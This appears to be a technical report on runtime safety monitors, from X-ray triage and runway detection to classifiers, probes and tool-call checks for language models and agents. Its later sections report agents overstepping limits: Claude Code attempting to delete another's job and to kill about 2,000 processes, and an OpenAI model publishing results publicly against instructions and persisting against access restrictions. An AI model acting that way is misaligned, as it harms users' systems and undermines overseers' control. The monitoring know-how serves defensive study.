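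The monitor needs little computation, taking less than a millisecond per image on a laptop. It can miss errors, because a box also contains combinations of activations that never occurred in training. It also needs plenty of examples. On a set of traffic signs with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, Henzinger and colleagues had to use coarser clusters and enlarge the boxes by 10%.

Keeping only correct predictions in step 2 makes sense because activations from errors would stretch the boxes to include cases the monitor should flag. Guérin and colleagues tested this on a simpler version of the monitor without clusters. The average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of alarms that were real errors stayed at 68%. The gain is small, but filtering out the errors takes almost no extra effort.

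Uncertainty methods estimate how far to trust each prediction. An ensemble runs several models and measures their disagreement. Monte Carlo dropout runs one model several times with random parts switched off, which requires access to the network. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. It uses labelled cases to build sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate, as long as new cases resemble the labelled ones. If the set for an X-ray contains both "urgent" and "routine", the monitor can flag it. Measuring disagreement can miss errors that the models share. In head scans, Fang and colleagues found that all five of their models shared nearly a quarter of the product's errors.

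Consistency monitors flag results that cannot all be right. In video, a detected pedestrian should not vanish for a single frame, and a car should not turn into a bicycle. A model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis should not jump from 10% to 80% without a new measurement. These checks often need only the model's outputs, so a deployer can add them to a product without access to its internals. Designing them requires knowledge of the application, and they miss errors that the model repeats consistently.

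### Learning a monitor from degraded data

Where ground truth is missing, a learned monitor has no examples of failure to learn from. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, create these examples by degrading data for which they already have the correct answers. They choose conditions that could harm the model and a way to simulate each one. They apply the simulated conditions to a clean dataset at several strengths and in every combination, then measure the model's accuracy on each degraded copy and label the copy with the level of risk that this accuracy implies. They then train a second model on the labelled copies to predict the risk level from an image, and test that model.

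Their demonstration used 4,110 images of German speed-limit signs and a classifier with 98% accuracy. To imitate haze of strength ε, they replaced each pixel x with (1 − ε)x + εC, where C is the colour of the haze. They imitated blur by averaging neighbouring pixels. Combining five strengths of haze with five of blur gave 25 datasets, with 102,750 images in total.

Each dataset's label depended on the classifier's accuracy on it: normal operation at 70% or above (15 datasets), limiting the car's speed between 40% and 70% (7 datasets), and stopping or handing over to a person below 40% (3 datasets). The monitor chose the right label for 92% of test images, while always answering "normal" would have been right for 60%.

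The result is promising but narrow. Vardal and colleagues tested the monitor only on the haze and blur it was trained on. They also shuffled the images before splitting them, so differently degraded copies of the same photograph could appear in both the training and test sets. Most importantly, each label describes a whole dataset. An image from a dataset with 70% accuracy counts as normal, even though the classifier misreads 30% of the signs in that dataset. The monitor therefore estimates how bad the conditions are and cannot tell which sign the classifier has misread.

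A hospital could use the process to detect blurred or noisy X-rays, starting from archived images with confirmed reports. It would not help with a clear image in which the heart hides part of the disease.

### Limiting actions with a backup controller

When a model controls a machine, engineers can limit the model's actions without judging how it chose them. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the machine, with a simple, well-understood controller as backup. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches to the backup before the machine reaches a state from which the backup could not recover.

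The point at which a monitor should switch to the backup controller depends on what the backup can do. Suppose a warehouse vehicle's backup can only brake. At speed v, with a brake response time of t and a deceleration of a, the vehicle needs a distance of vt + v²/(2a) to stop. If the brakes take half a second to respond and then slow the vehicle at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 3 metres to stop from 2 metres per second and 10 metres from 4 metres per second. A monitor that always switched 3 metres from an obstacle would therefore switch too late at the higher speed.

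Aviation has a standard for this approach, ASTM F3269-21. According to Torens and colleagues, a safety monitor checks the outputs of a complex function and switches control to a recovery function if they exceed a preset limit. Developers can use this as another route to certification when they cannot prove the complex function safe before deployment. A neural network studied by He and Schumann uses a camera to keep an uncrewed aircraft on the runway centreline. Torens and colleagues describe an application of the standard in which a monitor detects when such a network's performance drops and switches to another network or to a traditional controller.

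A monitor that limits the machine's behaviour can catch errors whatever their cause, including a software fault or an attack. But it needs a reliable measurement of the machine's state. If it takes the distance to a pedestrian from the same camera model that failed to see the pedestrian, it will miss the pedestrian too.

Some tasks have no useful backup of this kind. For example, no simple controller can tell whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung. The hospital could limit how long any image waits, but a 60-minute limit would require radiologists to read all 884 routine images within the hour and would cancel the benefit of sorting them.

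### Measuring what a monitor gains and costs

To compare such different monitors, a deployer needs measures that apply to all of them. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) defines three. Safety gain is how much safer the monitor makes the system. Residual hazard is how much less safe the monitored system is than one with a perfect model. Availability cost is how much useful work the system loses because of the monitor.

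In the general form of the three measures, each prediction has a safety score and a mission score that add up its later consequences, and the measures are average differences between these scores. This lets a team treat missing a pedestrian on the road as worse than missing one on the pavement. The safety gain can also be negative, because an alarm can itself cause danger, for example by making a car brake suddenly for no reason.

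When every result is either right or dangerously wrong and an alarm does no harm, residual hazard and availability cost reduce to the shares already used for the X-ray service. Safety gain is then the share of all cases in which the monitor flags a dangerous error. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's hazard without a monitor, and the catch rate is safety gain divided by that hazard.

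Suppose a monitor flags 50 of the hospital's 884 routine X-rays each day and catches one of the two missed urgent cases among them. Its catch rate is 50%, its safety gain and residual hazard are each 0.1%, and its availability cost is 4.9%. Fifty routine images chosen at random would contain a missed case about once every nine days, so this monitor would be about nine times better than chance. The comparison with chance is necessary because any monitor that flags enough cases will catch some errors.

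### The runway experiment

The experiment by Dario and colleagues shows how three types of monitor work together when a model has to find the runway in an image taken from a landing aircraft. Their operating-domain rules require the aircraft to be within a cone of normal landing approaches, with limits on its distance, vertical and lateral angles, roll, pitch and yaw. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 computer-generated training images (64%) met these limits. They removed the rest and trained a small object detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways, keeping 1,458 images of 5 other runways for validation.

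The monitors ran in sequence. The rules checked the aircraft's position and attitude, then an out-of-distribution detector checked the four image properties against quantile limits. After the model ran, a box monitor checked the activations in the last layer before the output.

The main test used 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 new runways, including some outside the operating domain. A result counted as correct only if the model produced no false detection and the overlap between its rectangle and the true one was at least 70% of the total area the two covered. By this strict standard, the model was wrong on 20.2% of images. The last column below is calculated from the published figures.

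| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of alarms that were real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| Rules | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution detector | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Box monitor | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| Rules and out-of-distribution detector | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% |
| Rules and box monitor | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
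| Out-of-distribution detector and box monitor | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

Together, the three monitors cut the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.105 by catching about 48% of the model's errors. They also stopped 39% of its correct results, or 31.1% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

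The paper also describes the monitors as complementary, because their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. That gain is less impressive when compared with chance. The model was wrong on 20.2% of images, so about 20% of alarms raised at random would have been real errors. The rules and the out-of-distribution detector barely beat that rate, while the box monitor almost doubled it. Adding either of the other monitors to the box monitor caught more errors, but only about as many as flagging the same number of extra images at random would have caught.

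The rules can still be useful. Nobody has established that the model is reliable outside the landing cone, so an operator may have to reject its results there even when they are right. The metric counts each such rejection against the rules.

In a further experiment, Dario and colleagues damaged the test images with five kinds of corruption at three levels of severity. The aircraft's position did not change, so the rules could not detect the damage. The other two monitors behaved very differently, as these six of the 15 cases show:

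| Corruption (severity) | Hazard with no monitor | Out-of-distribution detector: residual hazard | Out-of-distribution detector: availability cost | Box monitor: residual hazard | Box monitor: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness (3) | 0.605 | 0.000 | 0.395 | 0.401 | 0.098 |
| Defocus blur (1) | 0.246 | 0.173 | 0.267 | 0.192 | 0.082 |
| Fog (3) | 0.293 | 0.012 | 0.666 | 0.213 | 0.090 |
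| Frosted blur (2) | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 0.326 | 0.108 |
| Gaussian noise (1) | 0.319 | 0.000 | 0.679 | 0.280 | 0.114 |
| Gaussian noise (3) | 0.816 | 0.000 | 0.184 | 0.769 | 0.085 |

The out-of-distribution detector left no residual hazard under noise because it rejected nearly every image. That was sensible under severe noise, where the model was wrong on 82% of images, but under mild noise it also discarded the 68% that the model got right. The box monitor missed 94% of the errors under severe noise. Dario and colleagues explain that it relies on signals from the model, which the noise also disturbs. They recommend filtering out clearly damaged images first and using the box monitor on the rest. That would not have been enough for medium frosted blur, where each monitor alone missed about 85% of the errors.

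The study used one model, no real photographs and deliberately simple monitors, so its figures don't predict how a hospital's monitor would perform. Guerin and colleagues warn more generally that a monitor's results apply only to the model and operating domain they were measured on.

### Verifiable rules or learned monitors

The argument for using rules is that people can check them. An engineer can test a height limit just below, at and just above the boundary, and a regulator can read it. A radiologist who sees an alarm with the reason "patient aged 9" also knows what is wrong. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) recommends surrounding an unsafe learned component with simple monitors and controllers because engineers struggle to show before deployment that the component itself is safe.

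Rules only work if someone can write down what safe behaviour is. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) distinguishes systems with a clear safety specification, where a monitor can raise an alarm when the system violates it, from learned systems for which engineers have only examples. A monitor for the second kind has to predict from examples whether the current input is safe. For example, nobody can write a rule that describes every collapsed lung a model might miss. A learned monitor can be wrong for the same reasons as the model it checks, and it needs its own testing.

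Some engineers also object to relying on a simple monitor alone for safety. In interviews for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), one said that safety had moved from the model to the monitor, and that it should come from both. If only the monitor counts as safety-critical, engineers have to show that the model cannot interfere with it. This is harder in cars, where many programs share small computers.

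The case for rules is stronger when an independent sensor can measure the danger directly, for example as the distance to an obstacle or the height above the ground. When the danger depends on what an image shows, the deployer will probably also need a learned monitor, because rules there can only exclude cases the model was never meant to handle.

A sensible start for the X-ray service is a set of rules for age, body part and machine, plus limits on image quality, because the hospital can build these without the provider's help. The two urgent X-rays missed each day may well look ordinary and pass all of these checks. To catch them, the hospital could add a second model that reads the same images, or a box monitor if the provider supplies the activations and enough correctly classified examples. It should keep the added monitor only if, on stored images from past months, missed urgent X-rays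 are far more common among the flagged cases than the 2 in 884 expected by chance.

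## Adding monitors to language models and agents

Most monitors for perception and control models fit language models badly. A box monitor needs a fixed list of classes, but a language model writes free text. A language model's scores are probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word), so a low score may only mean that several wordings would do equally well. An out-of-distribution detector can miss a dangerous request that looks ordinary. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that requests for help with a cyberattack closely resemble common, useful questions from people who defend computer systems. Testing is also less conclusive because the same input can produce different outputs, as Rao and colleagues point out.

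An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Engineers can limit a vehicle's actions by measuring its distance from an obstacle, but the danger of an agent's action often depends on what the user wanted. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a safety check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In one example, a user asked the agent to "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job might have belonged to someone else. A rule against all deletions would also have blocked the agent when it had found the right job.

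Harm can also build up over several steps. Opening a patient list, compressing a file and uploading a file can each be part of routine work, but together they can send patients' data outside the hospital.

### Where to attach a monitor

Many deployers use a language model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the provider and receive the answer. They can see the text but not the model's internals, which limits where they can attach a monitor.

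| Monitor | What it reads | When it can act | Can an API customer install it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt classifier | The user's request | Before the model answers | Yes |
| Output classifier | The answer, ideally with the request | While the model writes, or before the user sees the text | Yes |
| Probe | The model's activations | While the model reads or writes | No, unless the provider offers one |
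| Tool-call check | The action the agent proposes | Before the action | Yes, if the customer's own software runs the tools |
| Review of the action sequence | All steps of the session so far | Between steps | Yes, if the customer logs every step |
| Reading of the written reasoning | The text in which the model works out what to do | Before the action | Only if the provider returns that text |

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built two classifiers, one for prompts and one for outputs. The team wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution. A language model generated example prompts and answers for each category, and the team used these to train the classifiers, which are themselves language models. At each token of the answer, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and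 the software stops the answer once this estimate passes a threshold. Because the classifier checks the answer as it is written, users can read it without waiting for the end.

Sharma and colleagues tested both classifiers on a sample of prompts from people whom Anthropic had invited to extract forbidden information. With only the model's own safety training, 14% of the attempts succeeded. Adding the prompt classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with its prompt, since some answers are hard to judge on their own (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026).

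Output classifiers, like the clinical note checkers that Abou Mrad and colleagues studied, are probably better at finding forbidden content than at noticing what is missing.

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations. In its simplest form, it gives each token t a score

p(t) = σ(w · x(t) + b)

Here x(t) is the list of activations at that token, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Probes add little computation because the model computes its activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion learned numbers, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion learned numbers needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. An organisation that runs an openly available model on its own servers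 can build a probe, but it may have to retrain the probe after updating the model.

A tool-call check examines each action before the agent carries it out. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fixed rules allow harmless actions, such as searching files or editing them inside the project folder. A classifier examines the rest, including shell commands and web requests. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, because the agent's explanations might persuade it to allow a bad action. When Anthropic added those explanations and the tools' results, the classifier performed worse. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

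Reviewing the whole action sequence can find harm that isn't visible in any single call, but the computation required grows quickly with the length of the session. If an agent takes 200 steps and a monitor rereads the full history after each one, the monitor reads 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 steps, about 100 times the length of the session. Reviewing the history after every tenth step cuts this to 2,100, but the agent can then take up to nine more steps after a harmful one before the next review. Storing intermediate results between reviews can reduce the computation in both cases.

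Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can search this text for signs of a harmful plan. Anthropic regards this as a complement to checks on actions. Checking actions can catch one that breaks a rule even if the model concealed its reasoning, while reading the reasoning might reveal a harmful aim behind an action that looks harmless. Anthropic gives no error rates for reading the reasoning, so a deployer has little basis for relying on it alone.

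### Combining a cheap check with an expensive one

Running a capable language model on every prompt, answer and tool call can cost as much as the model it monitors. Providers therefore often run a cheap check on all traffic and send only suspicious cases to an expensive one. If the cheap check costs c₁ per case, the expensive check costs c₂ and a share e of cases goes on to the expensive check, the average cost per case is

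C = c₁ + e × c₂

When a first check flags cases for a second, more resource-intensive check, and only the second can block a case, the combined catch rate is the share of dangerous cases that the first check flags multiplied by the share of those flagged dangerous cases that the second confirms.

Anthropic's tool-call check has two stages. A model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring on the side of blocking, and then reasons at length about anything it flagged. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. Both stages together missed 17% of dangerous actions and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones.

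Suppose an agent sends 10,000 calls a day to such a check, and 10 of them are dangerous. On average, the results would be:

| | Dangerous calls | Harmless calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheap check | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Cheap check flags | 9.3 | 849.2 | 858.5 |
| Expensive check blocks | 8.3 | 40.0 | 48.3 |

The expensive check confirms about 89% of the dangerous calls it receives, so the two checks together catch 93.4% × 89%, or about 83%, of all dangerous calls. If the cheap check costs 1 unit per call and the expensive check costs 3, the day's total is 10,000 + 3 × 858.5, or about 12,576 units. That averages 1.26 units per call, 58% less than running the expensive check on every call. About one in six blocked calls is dangerous.

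The two catch rates have to come from a test of the whole arrangement. The expensive check can't catch a dangerous call that the cheap check has let through. Suppose each check catches 90% of dangerous calls when tested separately. Together they catch 81% if their misses are unrelated, 90% if they miss exactly the same calls, and 80% if they never miss the same one.

The cost formula also shows where to look for savings. In Cunningham and colleagues' first system, a cheap classifier checked all traffic and sent about 10% on to a classifier that cost about three times as much. Taking the cost of the expensive check as 1, the average cost was 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43. The cheap classifier accounted for 77% of that, so sending on fewer cases would have saved little. They then replaced the cheap classifier with a probe that costs almost nothing and sent on about 5.5% of traffic. The formula gives an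 average cost of about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier figure, which agrees with the roughly eightfold saving they report.

For cases that reach the more compute-intensive classifier, the final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. Combining them helps because their scores on attacks differ more than the scores of two ordinary classifiers do.

Kramár and colleagues use a different rule for Gemini, Google's language model. Their system allows a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends it to a language model only if the score is in between. This saves money on both obvious attacks and obviously harmless prompts, but nothing corrects the probe when it gives a wrong score outside that middle range.

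### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

Sharma and colleagues estimated that their 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic says this increase was not statistically significant.

The 2026 paper compares four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

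| System | Running cost, with the older design as 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate prompt and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then expensive classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

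The 3.5 in the last row means 3.5% of the older monitor's cost, not a 3.5% increase in the cost of running Claude. If the older monitor added 23.7% to that cost, the new one adds about 0.8%, which fits the figure of roughly 1% in Anthropic's summary. Newer models and more efficient software also contributed to the savings. An updated classifier alone accounts for a factor of three in the 5.4-fold reduction between the second and third rows.

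Cunningham and colleagues compare their system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which overstates the improvement. Their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so refusals fell by about a third on that comparison, and the system with two ordinary classifiers refused even less. These rates include correct refusals, so the rate of false refusals is at most 0.05%, or one request in 2,000. The team measured the 0.05% during a month in shadow mode, from December 2025 to January 2026, running the system on real traffic without acting on its output.

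The rules also affect the refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues report a rate of about 1.74% for classifiers that they trained by the same method on a different constitution. A deployer with its own list of forbidden content should therefore not expect to match Anthropic's figures.

The evidence is weak that the cheapest system is also the hardest to attack, though its cost saving is much better established. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in this newer system in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the system with two ordinary classifiers. If the two were equally hard to attack, testers would still have found no more than one in the newer system about half the time.

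### What the Gemini probes cost

Kramár and colleagues tested probes that read prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and look for requests to help with cyberattacks. They compared them with language models that received a written instruction to classify the same prompts. Four of their 16 monitors show the main differences:

| Monitor | False alarms: ordinary coding requests | False alarms: harmless security questions | Missed attacks: short prompts | Missed attacks: very long prompts | Missed attacks: conversations |
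|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% |
| Simple averaging probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |

The simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt. In a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens, a short harmful passage hardly changes the average. The selected probe computes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and takes the highest result. It handled long prompts well even though the team trained it only on short ones. Training another type of probe directly on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones.

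A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model monitor. But on a service that handles a million ordinary coding requests a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would mean 7,000 false alarms a day. That is a strong reason to add a second check before refusing any request.

Combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues report that the combination can do this at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. They also report that sending 8% of cases to Flash gives a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. The two figures probably describe different settings, because using Flash to check 8% of prompts of average length would cost about a twelfth as much as checking them all. The error bars are wide and often overlap, so the ranking of the combinations is uncertain.

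Google has used these findings to put probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses. The published tests cover only prompts and only cyberattacks, so they give no error rates for probes that read the model's answers.

### Comparing a tool-call check with human approval

Before it had automatic checks, Claude Code asked the user to approve each risky action. Anthropic found that users approved 93% of these requests and suspected that many had stopped reading them. The automatic check replaces this approval, so its errors are best judged against what users actually catch.

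The 17% miss rate in the worked example is based on only 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The false-alarm rate is more certain because it is based on 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's employees. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the work's history.

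Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares an automatic check with human reviewers. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers blocked 143 commands, or 13.6%. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 commands that the check missed. People also became less careful during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

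The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer whose own database is at risk. Anthropic also sells the product. Its figures from real use show the same pattern. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This evidence is weaker because a model graded the harm and users may choose manual approval for riskier work.

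During one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of running software and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. A check of this kind flagged the commands before they ran.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the trial. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

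### How OpenAI restored a long-running agent

Checks on single calls become less adequate as agents work for longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took actions that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed. In one case, it was told to post results only to the company's internal chat, but it also published them on a public code website. Earlier models had given up when they met restrictions on outside access, but this one kept trying for an hour.

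OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions. It gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. If the monitor finds signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the session and can resume it if the alarm was false.

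To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the missed ones as low severity. One of these was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out and did no damage. A deployer that rates severity by what an action could have done, instead of what it did, might have rated this one as more severe.

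OpenAI then restored limited access. In its July account, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. It said that the monitor's first version was deliberately conservative and that it was still working to reduce needless interruptions, but it gave no catch rate, false-alarm rate or running cost. Because OpenAI retrained the model and added the monitor in the same period, this result does not show how much the monitor contributed. To find out, OpenAI would have to run the retrained model on the same tasks with the monitor recording alarms but not pausing anything, and count how many harmful sequences it flagged in time.

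## Setting the alarm threshold

Most monitors score each case, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a score triggers an alarm. A looser threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. When dangerous errors are rare, even a good monitor will usually raise far more false alarms than true ones.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor examines N cases and the model has made a dangerous error in a share e of them. The monitor's catch rate is c. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of the model's correct results that it flags. (The availability cost counts the same false alarms as a share of all cases in the service.) The monitor then raises N × e × c true alarms and N × (1 − e) × f false ones. Dividing the true alarms by the total cancels N:

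share of alarms that are true = ec / (ec + (1 − e)f)

In the X-ray service, the monitor examines the 884 images labelled routine. Two of them are urgent, so e is 0.23%. The hospital is considering two thresholds:

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 60% | 30% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| True alarms a day | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| False alarms a day | 44.1 | 8.8 |
| Extra readings a day | 45.3 | 9.4 |
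| Share of alarms that are true | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Urgent cases still missed each day | 0.8 | 1.4 |

With the loose threshold, a radiologist opens about 37 correctly labelled images for each missed urgent one. The monitor is still useful, because a flagged image is nearly 12 times as likely to be urgent as a random image labelled routine. For half the alarms to be true while the monitor catches the same share of missed urgent images, it could flag only about one in 735 of the correctly labelled images.

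Improving the model lowers the share of alarms that are true. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) shows that this share falls towards zero as the event becomes rarer, if the other two rates stay the same. If the provider halved the model's misses to one a day, only 1.3% of the loose threshold's alarms would be true.

False alarms follow the same arithmetic in AI monitoring as in medical screening. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it.

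Vendors' tests often hide the problem because they contain a far higher share of errors or attacks than real use does. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined 11 evaluations of monitors for agents that an attacker has taken over, and found that attacks made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it would score a random attacked session above a random harmless one 87.9% of the time. AUROC doesn't depend on how common attacks are, but the share of alarms that are true does. On their test set, where about half the sessions were attacked, roughly 80% of the detector's alarms would be true. If only 2% of sessions were attacked, 7.6% of alarms would be true, or one for about every 12 false alarms.

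The false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless cases the test includes. The same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions and 38.7% of harmless sessions chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. A hospital should therefore measure its monitor's false-alarm rate on its own routine images, including awkward ones such as images showing implants or old scars.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

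A deployer can choose between thresholds by comparing their expected costs. If M is the number of dangerous errors still missed each day and F the number of false alarms, then

expected daily cost = M × (cost of a miss) + F × (cost of a false alarm)

The costs need not be in money. The hospital group could ask its clinicians how many needless readings they would accept to prevent one missed urgent case. With a needless reading costing 1 unit, the results would be:

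| Cost of a miss | No monitor | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 22.8 | 52.1 |
| 30 | 60 | 50.8 | 68.1 |
| 100 | 200 | 148.8 | 124.1 |

Using no monitor is best if a miss is less than about 15 times as bad as a needless reading. The strict threshold is best between about 15 and 59 times, and the loose threshold is best above that. The loose threshold is therefore the best choice for clinicians who think a delay in finding a collapsed lung is as bad as hundreds of extra readings, even though only 2.6% of its alarms are true.

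It is easy to make a mistake here by looking only at averages. Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one adds about 36 alarms a day, of which 0.6 are true. That is 1.7%, lower than the 2.6% for all the loose threshold's alarms together, and it is the extra alarms that the hospital has to justify. In general, flagging a case is worthwhile if the probability p that the model has made a dangerous error satisfies

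p > (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 1%. The deployer can apply the rule directly only if the monitor's scores are accurate probabilities, and often they are not. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 from the hospital model they tested did not mean a 60% risk. It is safer to count the misses and false alarms at several thresholds on past cases.

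Clinicians may not agree on a single cost ratio. Dutta and colleagues used decision curve analysis, which repeats the comparison over a range of ratios and shows where using the model is better than treating everyone or no one. If the same threshold is best across the range clinicians consider reasonable, they don't need to agree on one ratio.

The cost of a false alarm also depends on the fallback, and it is much higher where the alarm can itself cause an accident.

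### The limit set by staff capacity

The cost rule assumes that someone deals with every alarm in time. If each extra reading takes 4 minutes, the loose threshold needs 3 hours of a radiologist's time a day and the strict one about 38 minutes.

Suppose the radiologists can take on only 20 extra readings a day. With the loose threshold, they would open 20 of the 45 flagged images in time. If they picked those 20 at random, they would find about 0.5 missed urgent cases a day, fewer than the 0.6 they would find by opening all 9 images flagged by the strict threshold. A monitor that raises more alarms than staff can review can therefore give less protection than a stricter one, even before staff start to distrust its alarms. The best threshold for this hospital is probably between the two, producing slightly fewer than 20 alarms a day.

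A daily average can also hide short overloads. The loose threshold would produce an average of two alarms an hour, but even if X-rays arrived evenly around the clock, about one hour each day would have five or more. Real departments have busy mornings and quiet nights, so they should compare the number of alarms in the busiest hour with the number of staff on duty then. A team whose only job is to check alarms can work with a looser threshold than a radiologist who has to interrupt other work.

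### False alarms from several monitors

Each monitor added to a system brings its own false alarms. If any one monitor can raise the alarm and their false alarms are unrelated, the combined false-alarm rate is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₖ)

Five monitors that each flag 1% of correct results will together flag 4.9%. In the X-ray service, that means 43 false alarms a day, almost as many as one monitor raises at the loose threshold.

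The benefit to the hospital depends on whether the monitors catch different misses. Suppose each of the five catches 30% of the misses. If their catches are independent, together they catch 83%, compared with 60% for the loose threshold. If they all catch the same misses, they still catch only 30%, and just 1.4% of their alarms are true.

Requiring monitors to agree reduces false alarms, but more misses go uncaught. If two of these monitors must both flag an image and their results are unrelated, about two-thirds of the alarms are true, but the pair catches only 9% of the misses.

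Combining scores with a learned model doesn't necessarily reduce false alarms. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of detectors. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of the single detector's alarms would be true but only 13% of the ensemble's, because the ensemble's false-alarm rate was 9.4 times as high.

Repeated checks by one monitor add up in the same way. If a monitor checked a patient every 15 minutes with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each time, a patient with nothing wrong would have a 62% chance of at least one false alarm in a day. The real figure would be lower because successive checks on a patient tend to give similar scores.

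### Conformal calibration

A threshold that works for one model may not suit another. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) tested two publicly available detectors on 4,306 images. With both alarm thresholds set at 0.5, one detector missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other 8.4%.

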